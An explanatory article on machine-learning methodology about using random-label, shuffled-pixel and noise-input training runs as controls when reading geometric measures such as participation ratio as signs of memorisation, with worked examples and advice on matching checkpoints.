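# Random-label and shuffled-data training runs as controls for geometric signs of memorisation

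## What a memorising control run is for

A memorising control run repeats a neural network's training with randomised labels or inputs, so that the network can fit its training data only by memorising it, which means learning associations that don't help on new examples. The control serves as a baseline for the real run, which is the ordinary training run on the original data. Researchers measure the same property of the network's internals in both runs and check whether the results differ.

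The properties in question describe the geometry of a network's activations. An image classifier passes each image through a stack of layers, and each unit in a layer computes one number, its activation, from the output of the layer below. A layer with 512 units gives 512 activations per image, which researchers can treat as the coordinates of a point in 512-dimensional space. The points for a set of images form the layer's activation cloud, and the points for one class, such as cats, form a class manifold. Training changes the network's weights, the numbers that connect one layer to the next. Researchers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training, and can compute the cloud from each one to track whether it spreads, flattens or breaks into clumps.

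Changes in the geometry of a network's representations can look like evidence of what it has learned. In *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks*, Stephenson, Padhy and colleagues (2021) trained image classifiers with a fraction of the labels scrambled. They concluded that memorisation happens mostly in the deeper layers, where class manifolds shrink in radius and dimension. In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) followed two families of language models, OLMo and Pythia, through training. They found a phase of expanding dimensionality that coincides with the peak of n-gram memorisation, the reproduction of short word sequences from the training text.

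Memorisation goes with falling dimension in one study and rising dimension in the other. The findings don't contradict each other, because Stephenson and colleagues measured single classes in image classifiers while Li and colleagues measured whole clouds in language models. But in a third network, the direction in which a dimension curve bends cannot show whether the network has memorised its data or found reusable structure. Geometry can also change without a matching change in what a network has stored. *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models* (2026) describes small language models whose global geometry weakens during prolonged training while they keep what they learned about the prompts they had seen.

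### The participation ratio

"Dimension" needs a definition before anyone can compare two runs. A common choice is the participation ratio. Take the covariance matrix of the activation cloud. Its eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, … give the variance of the cloud along each of its principal directions, and

participation ratio = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

Suppose a cloud has eigenvalues 4, 1 and 1. Their sum is 6, which squares to 36, and their squares add up to 16 + 1 + 1 = 18, so the participation ratio is 36/18 = 2. The ratio is below 3, even though the cloud extends in three directions, because one direction carries two thirds of the variance. If the same variance were spread evenly, with eigenvalues 2, 2 and 2, the ratio would be 36/12 = 3.

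*Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) describes the participation ratio as a soft count of the nonzero eigenvalues. The softness is useful because very small eigenvalues barely affect the count. Adding a fourth eigenvalue of 0.01 to the example raises the rank of the matrix from 3 to 4, but raises the participation ratio only from 2 to about 2.01.

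The ratio also depends on how much data goes into it. Chun and colleagues show that, for large samples and under some regularity assumptions, the usual estimate γ̂ of a true value γ from P inputs and Q units follows roughly

1/γ̂ ≈ 1/P + 1/Q + 1/γ.

If the true participation ratio is 100 and there are 1,000 units, the estimate is about 83 from 1,000 images and about 63 from 200. A researcher who measured the real run on the larger set and the control on the smaller would find the control about a quarter lower, even if the underlying clouds were identical. Both runs therefore need the same number of inputs and units, or a corrected estimator such as the one Chun and colleagues propose. The participation ratio is also a linear measure, so a thin but curved sheet can score high on it. Intrinsic dimension counts the coordinates needed locally, so it can stay low for the same sheet.

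### Why random labels force memorisation

A random-label run gives each training image a label chosen uniformly at random from the classes and keeps that label throughout training. Because the images don't predict their labels, whatever the network does to get one training image right carries no information about the label of a new one. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) states that with k classes, accuracy on test images should be no better than the 1/k of random guessing. The labels must stay fixed because the network would have nothing stable to fit if they were redrawn on every pass through the data.

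Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) made this procedure famous in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They trained standard image classifiers once on the true labels and once on a copy of the data with random labels, keeping the hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) the same. They mainly used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. A small version of the Inception network, with about 1.65 million parameters and no explicit regularisation (an added penalty or noise meant to discourage overfitting), reached 100% training accuracy in both cases. Its test accuracy was 85.75% after training on true labels and 9.78%, which is chance level, after training on random ones.

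The larger test was ImageNet, with over a million training images in 1,000 classes. Without regularisation, the full Inception network fitted 95.20% of the random labels and classified 0.11% of test images correctly, compared with 59.80% when trained on true labels. Fitting random labels took longer than fitting true ones, but only by a small constant factor. Zhang and colleagues also scrambled or replaced the pixels, and the networks fitted that data too, starting to converge sooner than they did on natural images with random labels. They suggest this is because random images lie further apart than photographs of the same kind of object, which makes arbitrary labels easier to fit.

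The random-label experiments were aimed at classical learning theory, not at a geometric measurement. That theory explained good test performance by a model's limited capacity, since a model that can fit only simple patterns will do about as well on new data as on old. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) states the prediction that networks that were simple in this sense would have high training error on random labels. Their training error was not high, and Zhang and colleagues concluded that these networks have enough effective capacity to memorise the entire training set.

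That result concerns what the networks can do, and it doesn't necessarily mean that a network trained on true labels memorises them. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) set out to test whether it does. They defined memorisation operationally, as the behaviour of networks trained on noise, and looked for differences between that and how networks behave in ordinary training.

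In one experiment, researchers trained a network for one pass through the data from 100 different random starting points and recorded how often it misclassified each of 1,000 examples. On real data, the network got some examples right nearly every time and others wrong nearly every time. With random inputs, the error rates varied no more between examples than chance would produce, as one would expect if the examples had nothing in common. Natural images with random labels fell in between, which suggests that the network was using some shared patterns even when the labels were random.

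Arpit and colleagues also found that the network learned simple patterns first. When they randomised between 20% and 80% of the labels, accuracy on clean validation images peaked before the network had fitted the training set, then fell as it fitted the noise. Early and late checkpoints from a partly randomised run can therefore reflect quite different kinds of learning, and only the late ones show substantial memorisation.

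Even pure memorisation is not quite a matter of storing each example independently. Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, trained 20 networks from different starting points on the same random labels for CIFAR-10. The networks ended in near-perfect agreement on the training images but disagreed, with growing confidence, on images they had not seen, which looks like arbitrary storage. But the number of times a network had to see each example before it fitted the set fell as the training set grew, although the additional labels were unrelated to the old ones. If the network stored each example independently, that number would not have changed. Arpit and colleagues had reported the opposite trend, with more passes needed for larger sets and especially for noisy ones. The two groups used different architectures and training settings, and the disagreement is unresolved.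 Attri and Guth do not claim to know what causes their result.

### Three baselines that are easy to confuse

Randomness can enter an interpretability study in the weights before training, in the training data, or in the analysis of a finished network. People call all three random baselines, but they test different things.

An untrained network, with the same architecture but random weights, tests whether the architecture and inputs produce the sign without any learning. If the sign appears there too, learning is not needed to explain it. This possibility is more serious than it sounds. Zhang and colleagues found that a simple classifier had a 46% test error on raw CIFAR-10 pixels, but 17% when the images first passed through 32,000 random, untrained convolutional filters. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports that a simple probe (a small classifier fitted to a network's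 activations) could predict the sentiment of film reviews to a nontrivial degree from a randomly initialised BERT, a standard text model.

Shuffling labels only at the analysis stage leaves the trained network unchanged. The researcher randomly assigns labels to the network's activations and repeats the analysis. If the random grouping scores as well as the true one, the result comes from the analysis method. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, built the best-known version for probes on language models, in which each word type receives a random output and the probe has to learn the assignment. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains, low selectivity leaves it unclear whether the probe found the property in the network or exploited something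 spurious.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on a control task dropped substantially when the probe moved from a trained model to a random one, so the score reflects the network's activations as well as the power of the probe. For geometry, a bigger problem with shuffling labels after training is that the participation ratio of a whole activation cloud doesn't use labels, so the shuffle leaves it unchanged. Shuffling labels at the analysis stage can therefore test a claim about class manifolds, but not one about the dimension of the cloud as a whole.

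A control run puts the randomness into the training data and then trains the network until it fits. The explanation it removes is that any network which succeeds in fitting labels to these inputs, with this architecture and this optimiser, would show the sign. Neither of the cheaper checks touches that. Take tight groups of activations in the last layers. An untrained network may show no such groups, and shuffling labels after training would destroy the ones that a trained network has, so the groups pass both checks and look like learned categories. Yet Stephenson and colleagues found that, by the end of training, examples with scrambled labels had formed separable groups too, each collected around a label that meant nothing. (In its extreme form the tightening goes by the name of neural collapse.)

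In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) ran an untrained-network test and a randomised-training test on saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image on which a classifier supposedly relies. In the first test, they replaced trained weights with random ones, and the maps from a method called Guided Backpropagation barely changed. The method is therefore of little use for debugging a model, since debugging depends on what the weights are. In the second, they trained small networks on scrambled labels to above 95% training accuracy, and the method's maps changed visibly but still marked most of the digit as relevant. This second test checks whether the maps depend on the relation between images and labels. Adebayo and colleagues give the example of CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses. If an explanation stays the same when the diagnoses are randomised,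 it cannot have explained how scans relate to diagnoses.

### Reading the comparison

The same reasoning applies to geometry. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the participation ratio of a late layer falls from 60 to 12 over the real run, and someone takes this as evidence that the network has compressed its inputs into a few reusable features. If the ratio falls from 60 to 13 in the control run, the fall in the real run cannot by itself show task structure, because a similar fall happened where there was no task structure to find. The control doesn't show that the real run memorised, either, because the two networks may have reached similar numbers in different ways.

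Some signs fall into this category because they come from the inputs rather than the task. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, 2020) shows that first-layer weights line up with the statistics of the images under both random and true labels. These features are real and may well be useful.

If the control had stayed near 60, the claim about reusable features would be better supported, though not yet proven. The researcher deliberately changed only the relation between images and labels, but that also changes other things, such as the time needed to fit the data, and each of these could affect the number too.

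A sign that appears only in the control is a candidate marker of memorisation. For example, Arpit and colleagues used a measure they call loss-sensitivity, which estimates how strongly each training example affects the network's later errors. It was high for virtually every example in random data but only for a small subset in real data. They took this as evidence that the measure responds to memorisation, and that the network trained on real data probably was not memorising, or at least not in the way that random data requires. That qualification is needed because a control run shows what a network looks like when it has to memorise everything. A real run that stores a few hundred odd examples while learning the rest properly might leave a much fainter trace, or a different one.

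## Choosing what to randomise

Researchers can randomise a training set in several ways, each of which removes something different. Permuting the labels breaks the link between images and labels but leaves the images unchanged, so the images can't be the cause of any change in the geometry. Replacing the images with noise breaks the same link but also changes the input to every layer, so a difference from the real run has more possible explanations.

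The table compares six options. For each control, the last column gives a claim that is wrong if the geometric sign appears in the control run. An epoch is one full pass through the training data.

| What the researcher randomises | What stays the same | Link between image and label | Can the network fit the training set? | Claim the control tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All labels, permuted once | All images; the exact number of labels per class | Gone | Yes, but more slowly than with true labels | The sign depends on how images relate to labels |
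| A fraction of the labels, permuted once | All images; the exact number of labels per class | Intact for the other examples | Usually, though only partly on some harder datasets | The sign changes with the amount of memorisation |
| All labels, redrawn every epoch | All images; label frequencies, at least on average | Gone, with no stable labels to memorise | No, accuracy stays near chance | The sign appears only if the network fits its labels |
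| Pixel positions, with one permutation for the whole dataset | Labels; pixel values; distances between images | Intact, but harder for some architectures to use | Yes, and the network can still generalise | The sign depends on which pixels are neighbours |
| Pixel positions, with a different permutation for each image | Labels; each image's mix of pixel values | Mostly gone, though brightness and colour may still help | Yes | The sign depends on shapes and textures |
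| The images themselves, replaced with noise | Labels; the mean and variance of the pixels | Gone | Yes | The sign depends on structure in the inputs |

Zhang and colleagues fitted CIFAR-10 under some version of every option here except redrawn labels.

### Permuting labels or drawing new ones

A researcher who wants to randomise every label can permute the existing labels among the images or draw a new one for each image. Permuting keeps the class sizes exactly, while drawing uniformly from all classes keeps them only on average, and only if the classes were equal to begin with. On CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images per class, independent uniform draws would typically change each class size by about 70 images, which hardly matters. But in a two-class dataset with 90% of the images in one class, uniform draws would turn the 90:10 split into roughly 50:50. The new class balance might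 then change the geometry by itself, apart from any effect of breaking the link between images and labels.

Shuffling the existing labels and drawing new ones at random both leave some labels correct by chance, about 10% with ten balanced classes. In a dataset with two classes split 90:10, shuffling would leave about 82% of labels correct (0.9² + 0.1²), so the network would have little to memorise and the control would be weak.

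A randomly drawn label is sometimes the correct one, so the share of labels that end up wrong is smaller than the share randomised. Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, give the expected fraction of wrong labels as ρ(N − 1)/N when a fraction ρ is redrawn uniformly from N classes. Randomising half the labels in a ten-class dataset therefore makes about 45% of all the labels wrong. The gap is largest with two classes. One experiment in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?* (2026) used 7,000 pictures of cats and dogs and gave 1,400 of them random labels. About 700 of those would have kept the right label, so only about 10% of the dataset's labels were wrong, although 20% had been randomised.

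Drawing each new label only from the wrong classes removes labels that are correct by chance, but the labels still carry information about the true class. Baygorrea and Gomes tried this on MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits, with a multilayer perceptron, a network built entirely from fully connected layers. After training with every label wrong, the network classified 0.5% of test images correctly, while a network that had learned nothing about the digits would have scored about 10%. To do so much worse, it had to recognise the digits well enough to avoid the right answer. No image of a seven carried the label "seven" in training, and the network learned that regularity and applied it to new images.

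A control with only wrong labels still teaches the network about the true classes, so it doesn't isolate memorisation. Including the 10% of labels that are right by chance makes the true class as likely as any other. Stephenson and colleagues therefore keep these examples in the permuted group when they analyse a network. Moving them out would leave a group whose labels are never right, and those labels would again carry information about the true classes, though on a smaller scale.

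### Randomising a fraction of the labels

A partly randomised run trains one network on both clean and scrambled examples, so a researcher can compare the two without differences between training runs affecting the result. Zhang and colleagues randomised each label independently with a set probability. Baygorrea and Gomes instead selected the same fraction of examples from every class, so that no class would be noisier than another by chance.

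Whether the network can fit such a set depends on the data. Zhang and colleagues fitted CIFAR-10 perfectly at every level of randomisation they tried. Stephenson and colleagues stopped training once accuracy passed 99% or after 1,000 epochs. Their networks memorised CIFAR-100, but networks trained in a similar way did not fully memorise Tiny ImageNet, a larger and more complex set.

Overall training accuracy is a poor measure of how much a network trained on partly randomised labels has memorised. Suppose a researcher randomises half the labels in a ten-class dataset, and the network learns the true classes perfectly but memorises nothing. It will match all of the clean labels and about 10% of the random ones, for a training accuracy of about 55%. Accuracy on the randomised examples alone is more informative, and its baseline without memorisation is about 10% in this case.

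Another choice is which images get the random labels. In an earlier set of experiments, *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?* gave random labels to pictures of automobiles, while the cats and dogs kept their true ones. The cats-and-dogs experiment described above checked whether the findings depended on randomising a separate kind of image. This check seems well worth copying in geometric work, because a network can easily tell cars from animals. If the memorised examples form a separate cluster in the activations, that might only be because they are cars.

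### Redrawing the labels every epoch

If every image gets a new random label on each pass, the network has nothing to memorise. With ten balanced classes, the best it can do is assign each class a probability of 10% for every image, for a cross-entropy loss (the usual training objective for classifiers) of ln 10, or about 2.30. Such a run is still useful alongside a memorising control because it uses the same images, architecture and optimiser, and its weights change throughout training, but the network never fits its labels. If the dimension of a layer falls here too, fitting labels isn't needed to explain the fall. Comparison with an untrained network can't establish this, because its weights haven't changed.

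In *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) gave an image classifier an extra output layer, trained to predict a fixed random label for each image, and penalised the rest of the network whenever that layer succeeded. On ImageNet, the penalty raised test accuracy by up to 1.5 percentage points. The gain might have come from less memorisation or from a side effect of the penalty, such as a change in the scale of the activations. As a sanity check, they reshuffled the random labels every epoch. The extra layer then stayed at chance and the penalty no longer improved test accuracy, which suggests that the gain came from less memorisation.

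The classifier in that experiment was also learning the true classes, and only the extra layer trained on labels that kept changing. The experiment therefore doesn't show what happens to the activation cloud when a whole network trains on redrawn labels. A researcher who wants to use such a run as a geometric baseline would have to measure its activation cloud directly.

Reshuffling the labels less often changes the experiment. *Leveraging Random Label Memorization for Unsupervised Pre-Training* (2018) describes a network that trained on one set of random labels for a fixed number of epochs, then continued training on a new set. It memorised the later sets much faster than the first. After the first reshuffle, the network therefore differs from a freshly initialised one, and its geometry may reflect earlier label sets as well as the current one.

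### Scrambling or replacing the images

A fixed pixel permutation moves each pixel position to the same new place in every image. The images look like static to a person but keep all the information about the class, so a network can still learn to classify test images permuted in the same way. The fixed permutation therefore controls for spatial layout without forcing memorisation. Reordering the coordinates also preserves the distances between images and the eigenvalues of their covariance matrix, so the participation ratio of the raw images doesn't change.

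Giving each image its own pixel permutation destroys much more structure. Pixel positions no longer correspond between images, and shapes and textures are lost. Each image keeps its set of pixel values, so a mostly blue picture stays mostly blue. If blue pictures are more often ships or aeroplanes, a network might still do a little better than chance on new images. Anyone using this as a memorisation control should check test accuracy before assuming that the images no longer carry information about the labels. Each image's permutation must also stay fixed throughout training, for the same reason that random labels must.

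Replacing the images with noise removes even their colours. Zhang and colleagues drew the pixels from a Gaussian distribution with the same mean and variance as the original dataset.

For geometric comparisons, noise inputs have a serious drawback. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers. If each is an independent draw with the same variance, the cloud of inputs spreads equally in all directions and its participation ratio is 3,072 before the network has done anything. Photographs start far lower, because neighbouring pixels tend to vary together. A control trained and measured on noise could then show a higher dimension in every layer simply because it started with a higher one. Label randomisation avoids the problem, since the researcher can pass exactly the same images through both networks. That is a good reason to make it the default and to use scrambled inputs only when the claim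 is about the inputs. (Shuffled text raises difficulties of its own, because word order carries so much of the meaning.)

### The same shuffle can do nothing or a great deal

How much a control changes depends on the architecture as well as the data. Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, put numbers on this by asking how many directions of movement a network needs in order to learn a task. They started from a network with D weights at random initial values θ₀ and restricted training to a random slice through the space of possible weights:

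θ = θ₀ + Pz.

Here P is a fixed random matrix with D rows and d columns, and training adjusts only the d numbers in z. They then raised d until the network reached 90% of the performance of a normally trained one.

Their toy example has 1,000 weights, and the only requirement is that the first hundred add up to 1, the second hundred to 2, and so on up to 10. These are ten constraints, and training succeeds once the slice has ten dimensions, so the other 990 directions are redundant.

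On ordinary MNIST, a fully connected network with 199,210 weights needed about 750 dimensions. LeNet, a small convolutional network with 44,426 weights, needed 290. Li and colleagues then applied one fixed permutation to the pixels of all the images. The fully connected network still needed 750, but LeNet now needed 1,400.

Reordering the pixels doesn't put a fully connected network at a disadvantage, because each first-layer unit takes a weighted sum of all the pixels. The reordering has the same effect as reordering the weights, and because the initial weights are random, the reordered version is as likely a starting point as the original. A convolutional network instead applies small filters to patches of neighbouring pixels, using the same filter weights at every position. Local filters and shared weights help only when nearby pixels are related. Li and colleagues also removed these features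 from LeNet on unshuffled digits. The requirement rose from 290 to 600 without shared weights, to 425 without local filters, and to 2,000 without either.

A fixed pixel shuffle doesn't work as a control for a fully connected network. The shuffled run is statistically the same as the real one, so its activation clouds will match apart from chance variation. Someone who saw the match might conclude that a geometric sign doesn't depend on the layout of the images, when the network never used the layout. The same shuffle substantially changes the problem for a convolutional network.

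Shuffling the labels had a much larger effect. A bigger fully connected network, with 959,610 weights, needed about 190,000 dimensions to memorise shuffled labels for 50,000 training images, compared with about 750 to learn the true labels. Li and colleagues scored the true-label task on validation images but the shuffled-label task on training images, because a network can't predict shuffled labels for unseen images better than chance. This difference in scoring can hardly explain a factor of about 250. The size of the network doesn't explain it either. Across 20 fully connected networks trained on true labels, the number of weights varied by a factor of 24 and the required dimension by a factor of only 1.33.

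The requirement did not grow in proportion to the number of labels:

| Random labels to memorise | Dimensions needed | Dimensions per label |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 90,000 | 18.0 |
| 25,000 | 130,000 | 5.2 |
| 50,000 | 190,000 | 3.8 |

Li and colleagues suggest that the network builds shared machinery for memorising, though they say the best interpretation isn't clear yet. The idea would fit the faster later rounds after a reshuffle. It also suggests that a control run on a tenth of the data may not behave like a smaller version of the full control, so it is safer to give the control as many examples as the real run.

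All of these figures count trainable directions in weight space, not the dimensions of an activation cloud. Li and colleagues call their quantity "intrinsic dimension", but other researchers use that name for the local dimension of activations. The network that needed 190,000 dimensions had 400 units in each hidden layer, so no activation cloud in those layers could have had more than 400 dimensions. The weight-space result is compatible with random labels either raising or lowering the dimension of those clouds.

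*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) compares true and random labels in a multilayer perceptron, a convolutional image network (VGG) and a recurrent network for sequences (LSTM). The inner layers had low rank (relatively few independent directions) with true labels and much higher rank with random ones. The pattern was similar in the LSTM, although it didn't fit its random labels perfectly. Real and control runs at least differed in the same direction across these three quite different architectures, whereas the differences produced by shuffling pixels were not in the same direction across two.

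### Graded randomisation

A real run and one fully randomised control give only two points, so they don't show how a geometric measure changes at intermediate levels of randomisation. In *Effective dimension of machine learning models*, Abbas, Sutter and colleagues (2021) randomised 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the training labels. They used fully connected networks with two hidden layers, with about 100,000 weights for MNIST and about 10 million for CIFAR-10. Each run ended when the training error reached zero or after 600 epochs. They repeated the series ten times from different initial weights and plotted the averages with standard deviations.

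Their measure, the local effective dimension, is a soft count of the weight directions that matter to the trained network's output. It uses the Fisher information matrix, which records how strongly small changes in the weights alter the predicted probabilities. After rescaling the matrix so that its eigenvalues λᵢ average 1, the version that they computed comes to

effective dimension = Σ log(1 + κλᵢ) / log κ.

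The constant κ depends on the number of training examples and was about 870 in these experiments. A direction with an eigenvalue of 1 counts as roughly one, a direction with 0.01 as about a third, and a direction with 0 as nothing. Dividing the total by the number of weights gives the share that is active. Like Li and colleagues' measure, this measure describes weights, not activations.

On both datasets, the active share and the error on test images rose with the proportion of random labels. Abbas and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the network needs more active parameters to fit more noise.

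A dose-response curve like this one is more informative than a single control because it shows whether a sign responds to a small amount of memorisation. Real runs probably sit near the low end of the curve, since few real datasets are mostly noise. If the sign stays flat until 80% of the labels are random, its absence from a real run is only weak evidence against memorisation. If it jumps at 20% and then levels off, it might detect memorisation but can't measure how much there is. If it rises and then falls again, a single control could miss the effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a layer's participation ratio is 12 with true labels, 30 with 40% random labels and 13 with all labels random. Comparing only the first and last values would suggest that memorisation makes almost no difference.

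Baygorrea and Gomes found a case in which the noise level changes the interpretation. They tracked mean statistical complexity, a statistic of the network's predictions that is zero when the network is completely unsure or completely certain and higher in between. It rose to a peak during training and then fell. With up to 40% of labels wrong, the peak came before the network started to memorise, but at higher noise levels it came during memorisation. A researcher who ran only one control might have taken the peak for a marker of memorisation if the labels were heavily randomised, or for an early warning if they were lightly randomised. Baygorrea and Gomes note that at high noise the peak came close to the point where average training confidence reached about 0.6, so they could not tell whether it reflected memorisation or that level of confidence.

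A smooth curve doesn't show what causes the change. Zhang and colleagues found that networks take longer to converge as the share of random labels increases, so a measure that drifts with training time would also rise steadily from one level to the next. Graded randomisation makes some accidental explanations less likely, but it can't rule out one whose effect grows with the share of random labels.

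The series by Abbas and colleagues also starts at 20% randomised labels. For a geometric control, it would be better to include 0%, so that the real run lies on the same curve as its controls, and to add a few levels below 20%, where the answer matters most. If the replacement labels are uniform draws from ten classes, about a tenth of them will be correct by chance, so levels of 20% to 100% on the horizontal axis correspond to about 18% to 90% wrong labels.

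Repeated runs are worthwhile, but what varies between them matters. Abbas and colleagues describe changing the initial weights. In the experiments by Stephenson and colleagues, the ten random seeds also changed how labels were assigned, while *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?* kept the data and labels fixed across seeds. With a fixed labelling, the error bars can't show how much the result depends on the particular random labels used. Changing only the labelling would leave out the effect of the starting weights, which Attri and Guth found to be large on images outside the training set. Varying both is safer, especially when the researcher measures the activation cloud on test images.

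## Training the control and comparing it checkpoint by checkpoint

A control run should use the same architecture, initial weights, images, image order, batch size and optimiser settings as the real run, and differ only in its labels. The researcher can match the initial weights by saving them once and loading them into both networks. The two networks then produce identical activation clouds for the same images at step 0. They diverge at the first update, when the different labels lead to different weight changes.

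The length of training is harder to copy. Random labels take longer to fit, so the two runs must differ either in the number of updates or in how well the network fits at the end. Learning-rate schedules add to the problem. Maennel and colleagues divided the learning rate by 3 after one third of the planned steps and again after two thirds. Under that rule, the rate would drop at epochs 10 and 20 in a real run of 30 epochs, and at epochs 30 and 60 in a control of 90. If both ran for 90 epochs, the drops would coincide, but at the first drop the control might still be fitting its labels long after the real run had fitted its own.

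The thesis *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* used a constant learning rate for both true and random labels. Zhang and colleagues had decayed the learning rate to zero, and their random-label runs converged only late in training, when the rate was already low. Comparing runs on that schedule would mix the effect of the labels with the effect of a low learning rate. The thesis also trained an image classifier with tenfold drops in the learning rate, and the effective rank of its weights (roughly, how many directions a weight matrix uses) changed sharply at those drops. An abrupt change in a geometric measure during training may therefore come from the learning rate schedule.

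Using a constant learning rate means retraining the real run as well, because it probably didn't use one. The researcher then has to check that the retrained network still shows the geometric sign that needed explaining.

A real run and its control may not be fully comparable even when their settings are identical. *Dataset Complexity Shapes Finite-Distance Loss Geometry in Neural Networks* (2026) examines the loss landscape, meaning the loss as a function of the weights, in networks that tell pairs of digits apart. Randomising the task while keeping the inputs fixed produced a pattern around the trained network that none of the selected natural tasks showed. The random task differed from the natural one in kind, not just in difficulty. This result comes from a narrow set of tasks, but if it holds more widely, no pairing of checkpoints can make a real run and its control fully equivalent.

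### Which checkpoints to compare

Suppose a researcher tracks the participation ratio (PR) of a late layer on a ten-class problem, with these invented results. Accuracy and loss are for the training set.

| Epoch | Real run: accuracy | Real run: loss | Real run: PR | Control: accuracy | Control: loss | Control: PR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 2.30 | 40 | 10% | 2.30 | 40 |
| 12 | 95% | 0.15 | 14 | 30% | 1.95 | 33 |
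| 36 | 100% | 0.005 | 9 | 95% | 0.30 | 15 |
| 44 | 100% | 0.004 | 9 | 98% | 0.15 | 12 |
| 60 | 100% | 0.002 | 8 | 100% | 0.02 | 10 |

The same checkpoint from the real run, with a ratio of 14, can look more or less compressed than the control depending on how the two runs are matched. When they are matched at epoch 12, the control's ratio is 33, which looks like strong evidence that true labels compress the layer. At 95% accuracy, the control's ratio is 15, so the difference almost disappears. At a loss of 0.15, it is 12, making the control the more compressed of the two.

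Comparing two runs at the same step rules out differences caused by the number of updates, such as the effect of weight decay or general drift in the weights. But it also compares a network that has fitted its labels with one that hasn't, so the control's 33 at epoch 12 may only mean that the control hasn't compressed the layer yet.

Matching checkpoints by training accuracy is a better way to test whether fitting labels is enough to produce the sign, which is the purpose of a memorising control. But the control has had three times as many updates by then, so anything that depends on training time will differ too. Equal accuracy can also reflect different kinds of learning midway through training. At 50%, a real run may have learned rough versions of the classes and memorised almost nothing, while a control has memorised about 44% of its labels and guesses the rest with 10% accuracy, since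 0.44 + 0.56 × 0.1 ≈ 0.5. Once both runs reach 100%, accuracy can't distinguish later checkpoints, but researchers can use the first checkpoint above a threshold they set in advance, such as 99%.

Training loss keeps falling after accuracy has reached its ceiling, so it can distinguish late checkpoints. However, it is an average, and very different distributions can have the same average. A loss of 0.5 might come from a network that gives every correct label a probability of about 61%, or from one whose loss is near zero on 90% of the examples and 5 on the rest. The second pattern is more plausible for a real run, because Arpit and colleagues found a clear divide between easy and hard examples in real data.

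Two checkpoints with equal losses near zero may also have little in common except the scale of their outputs, because rescaling the outputs is enough to change the loss. In a two-class network, if the correct class leads by a margin of 5 in the output scores, the loss is about 0.0067. Doubling the weights of the output layer (with no bias terms) doubles the margin to 10 and cuts the loss to about 0.000045, without changing any prediction or any activation in the last hidden layer.

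The choice of checkpoint also matters in published results. In *A Topological Signature of Learning under Noisy Labels*, Sun, Mo and colleagues (2026) measured loops in activation clouds using persistent homology. This method joins points within a threshold distance and measures each loop's persistence, which is how long it survives as the threshold rises. On CIFAR-10, they compared equally large sets of training examples with clean and corrupted labels. They detected no difference in persistence at epoch 10, but by epoch 50 the corrupted sets had higher persistence. The curves for clean and noisy training runs also crossed on CIFAR-10, so which run scored higher depended on the epoch. On CIFAR-100, the curves did not cross under any of the five versions of the measure.

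In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, the main directions of neighbouring weight matrices became aligned under both true and random labels. The alignment lasted with true labels but disappeared with random labels as training went on. A researcher who looked only at early checkpoints would have concluded that alignment does not depend on the labels.

The safest course is to plot the measure against both steps and training accuracy, and to state whether a claim relies on checkpoints matched by step or by accuracy. This requires dense checkpoints early in the real run, where accuracy can rise by tens of percentage points within an epoch. It also requires measuring accuracy on the entire training set, as Maennel and colleagues did for each network. An average over the epoch's mini-batches would combine results from many different weights and lag behind the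 true accuracy whenever it was rising quickly.

### Other differences that training introduces

Cross-entropy rewards large output scores, so the weights tend to grow during training, and they have more time to grow in a control that trains for longer. Uniform growth changes radii, distances and persistence, but not the participation ratio. If every activation doubles, every eigenvalue of the covariance matrix quadruples, and the factor cancels between the top and bottom of the ratio. Uneven growth changes the participation ratio too. For example, a cloud with eigenvalues 2, 2 and 2 has a ratio of 3, and doubling the activations along one direction makes the eigenvalues 8, 2 and 2, which lowers the ratio to 144/72 = 2.

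Sun and colleagues found that the average activation norm, a simple measure of scale, tracked the noise rate slightly better than raw persistence did. Across five experimental pipelines, the mean R² (the share of variance explained) was 0.936 for the norm and 0.908 for persistence. Both figures measure fit to the same data used to fit the curves, so they are weak evidence of how well either measure would predict noise in new networks. But they show why a geometric measure should have to outperform the activation norm before anyone credits it with detecting something subtler. The contrast between clean and corrupted examples on CIFAR-10 did remain after controlling for uniform scale.

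A researcher can make the same check by dividing each activation cloud by its average norm and repeating the analysis. This is safer than rescaling the weights during the run, which would interfere with training. (Maennel and colleagues rescaled weights between two rounds of training because scale changes the effective learning rate.)

Data augmentation can make a random-label run a poorer control for memorisation, because it shows the network altered copies of each training image, such as crops or mirror images, under the same label. Even if that label is random, the network learns that the copies belong together, which is true and may help on new images. Maennel and colleagues call this a weak supervisory signal and trained without augmentation to avoid it. They point to Exemplar-CNN, which learns useful features without any human labels. It in effect takes random labels to the limit of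 one class per image and adds heavy augmentation.

It therefore makes sense to switch augmentation off in both runs. If the original real run used augmentation, the researcher can retrain without it and compare all three networks. The difference between the two real runs roughly shows how much of the geometry comes from augmentation.

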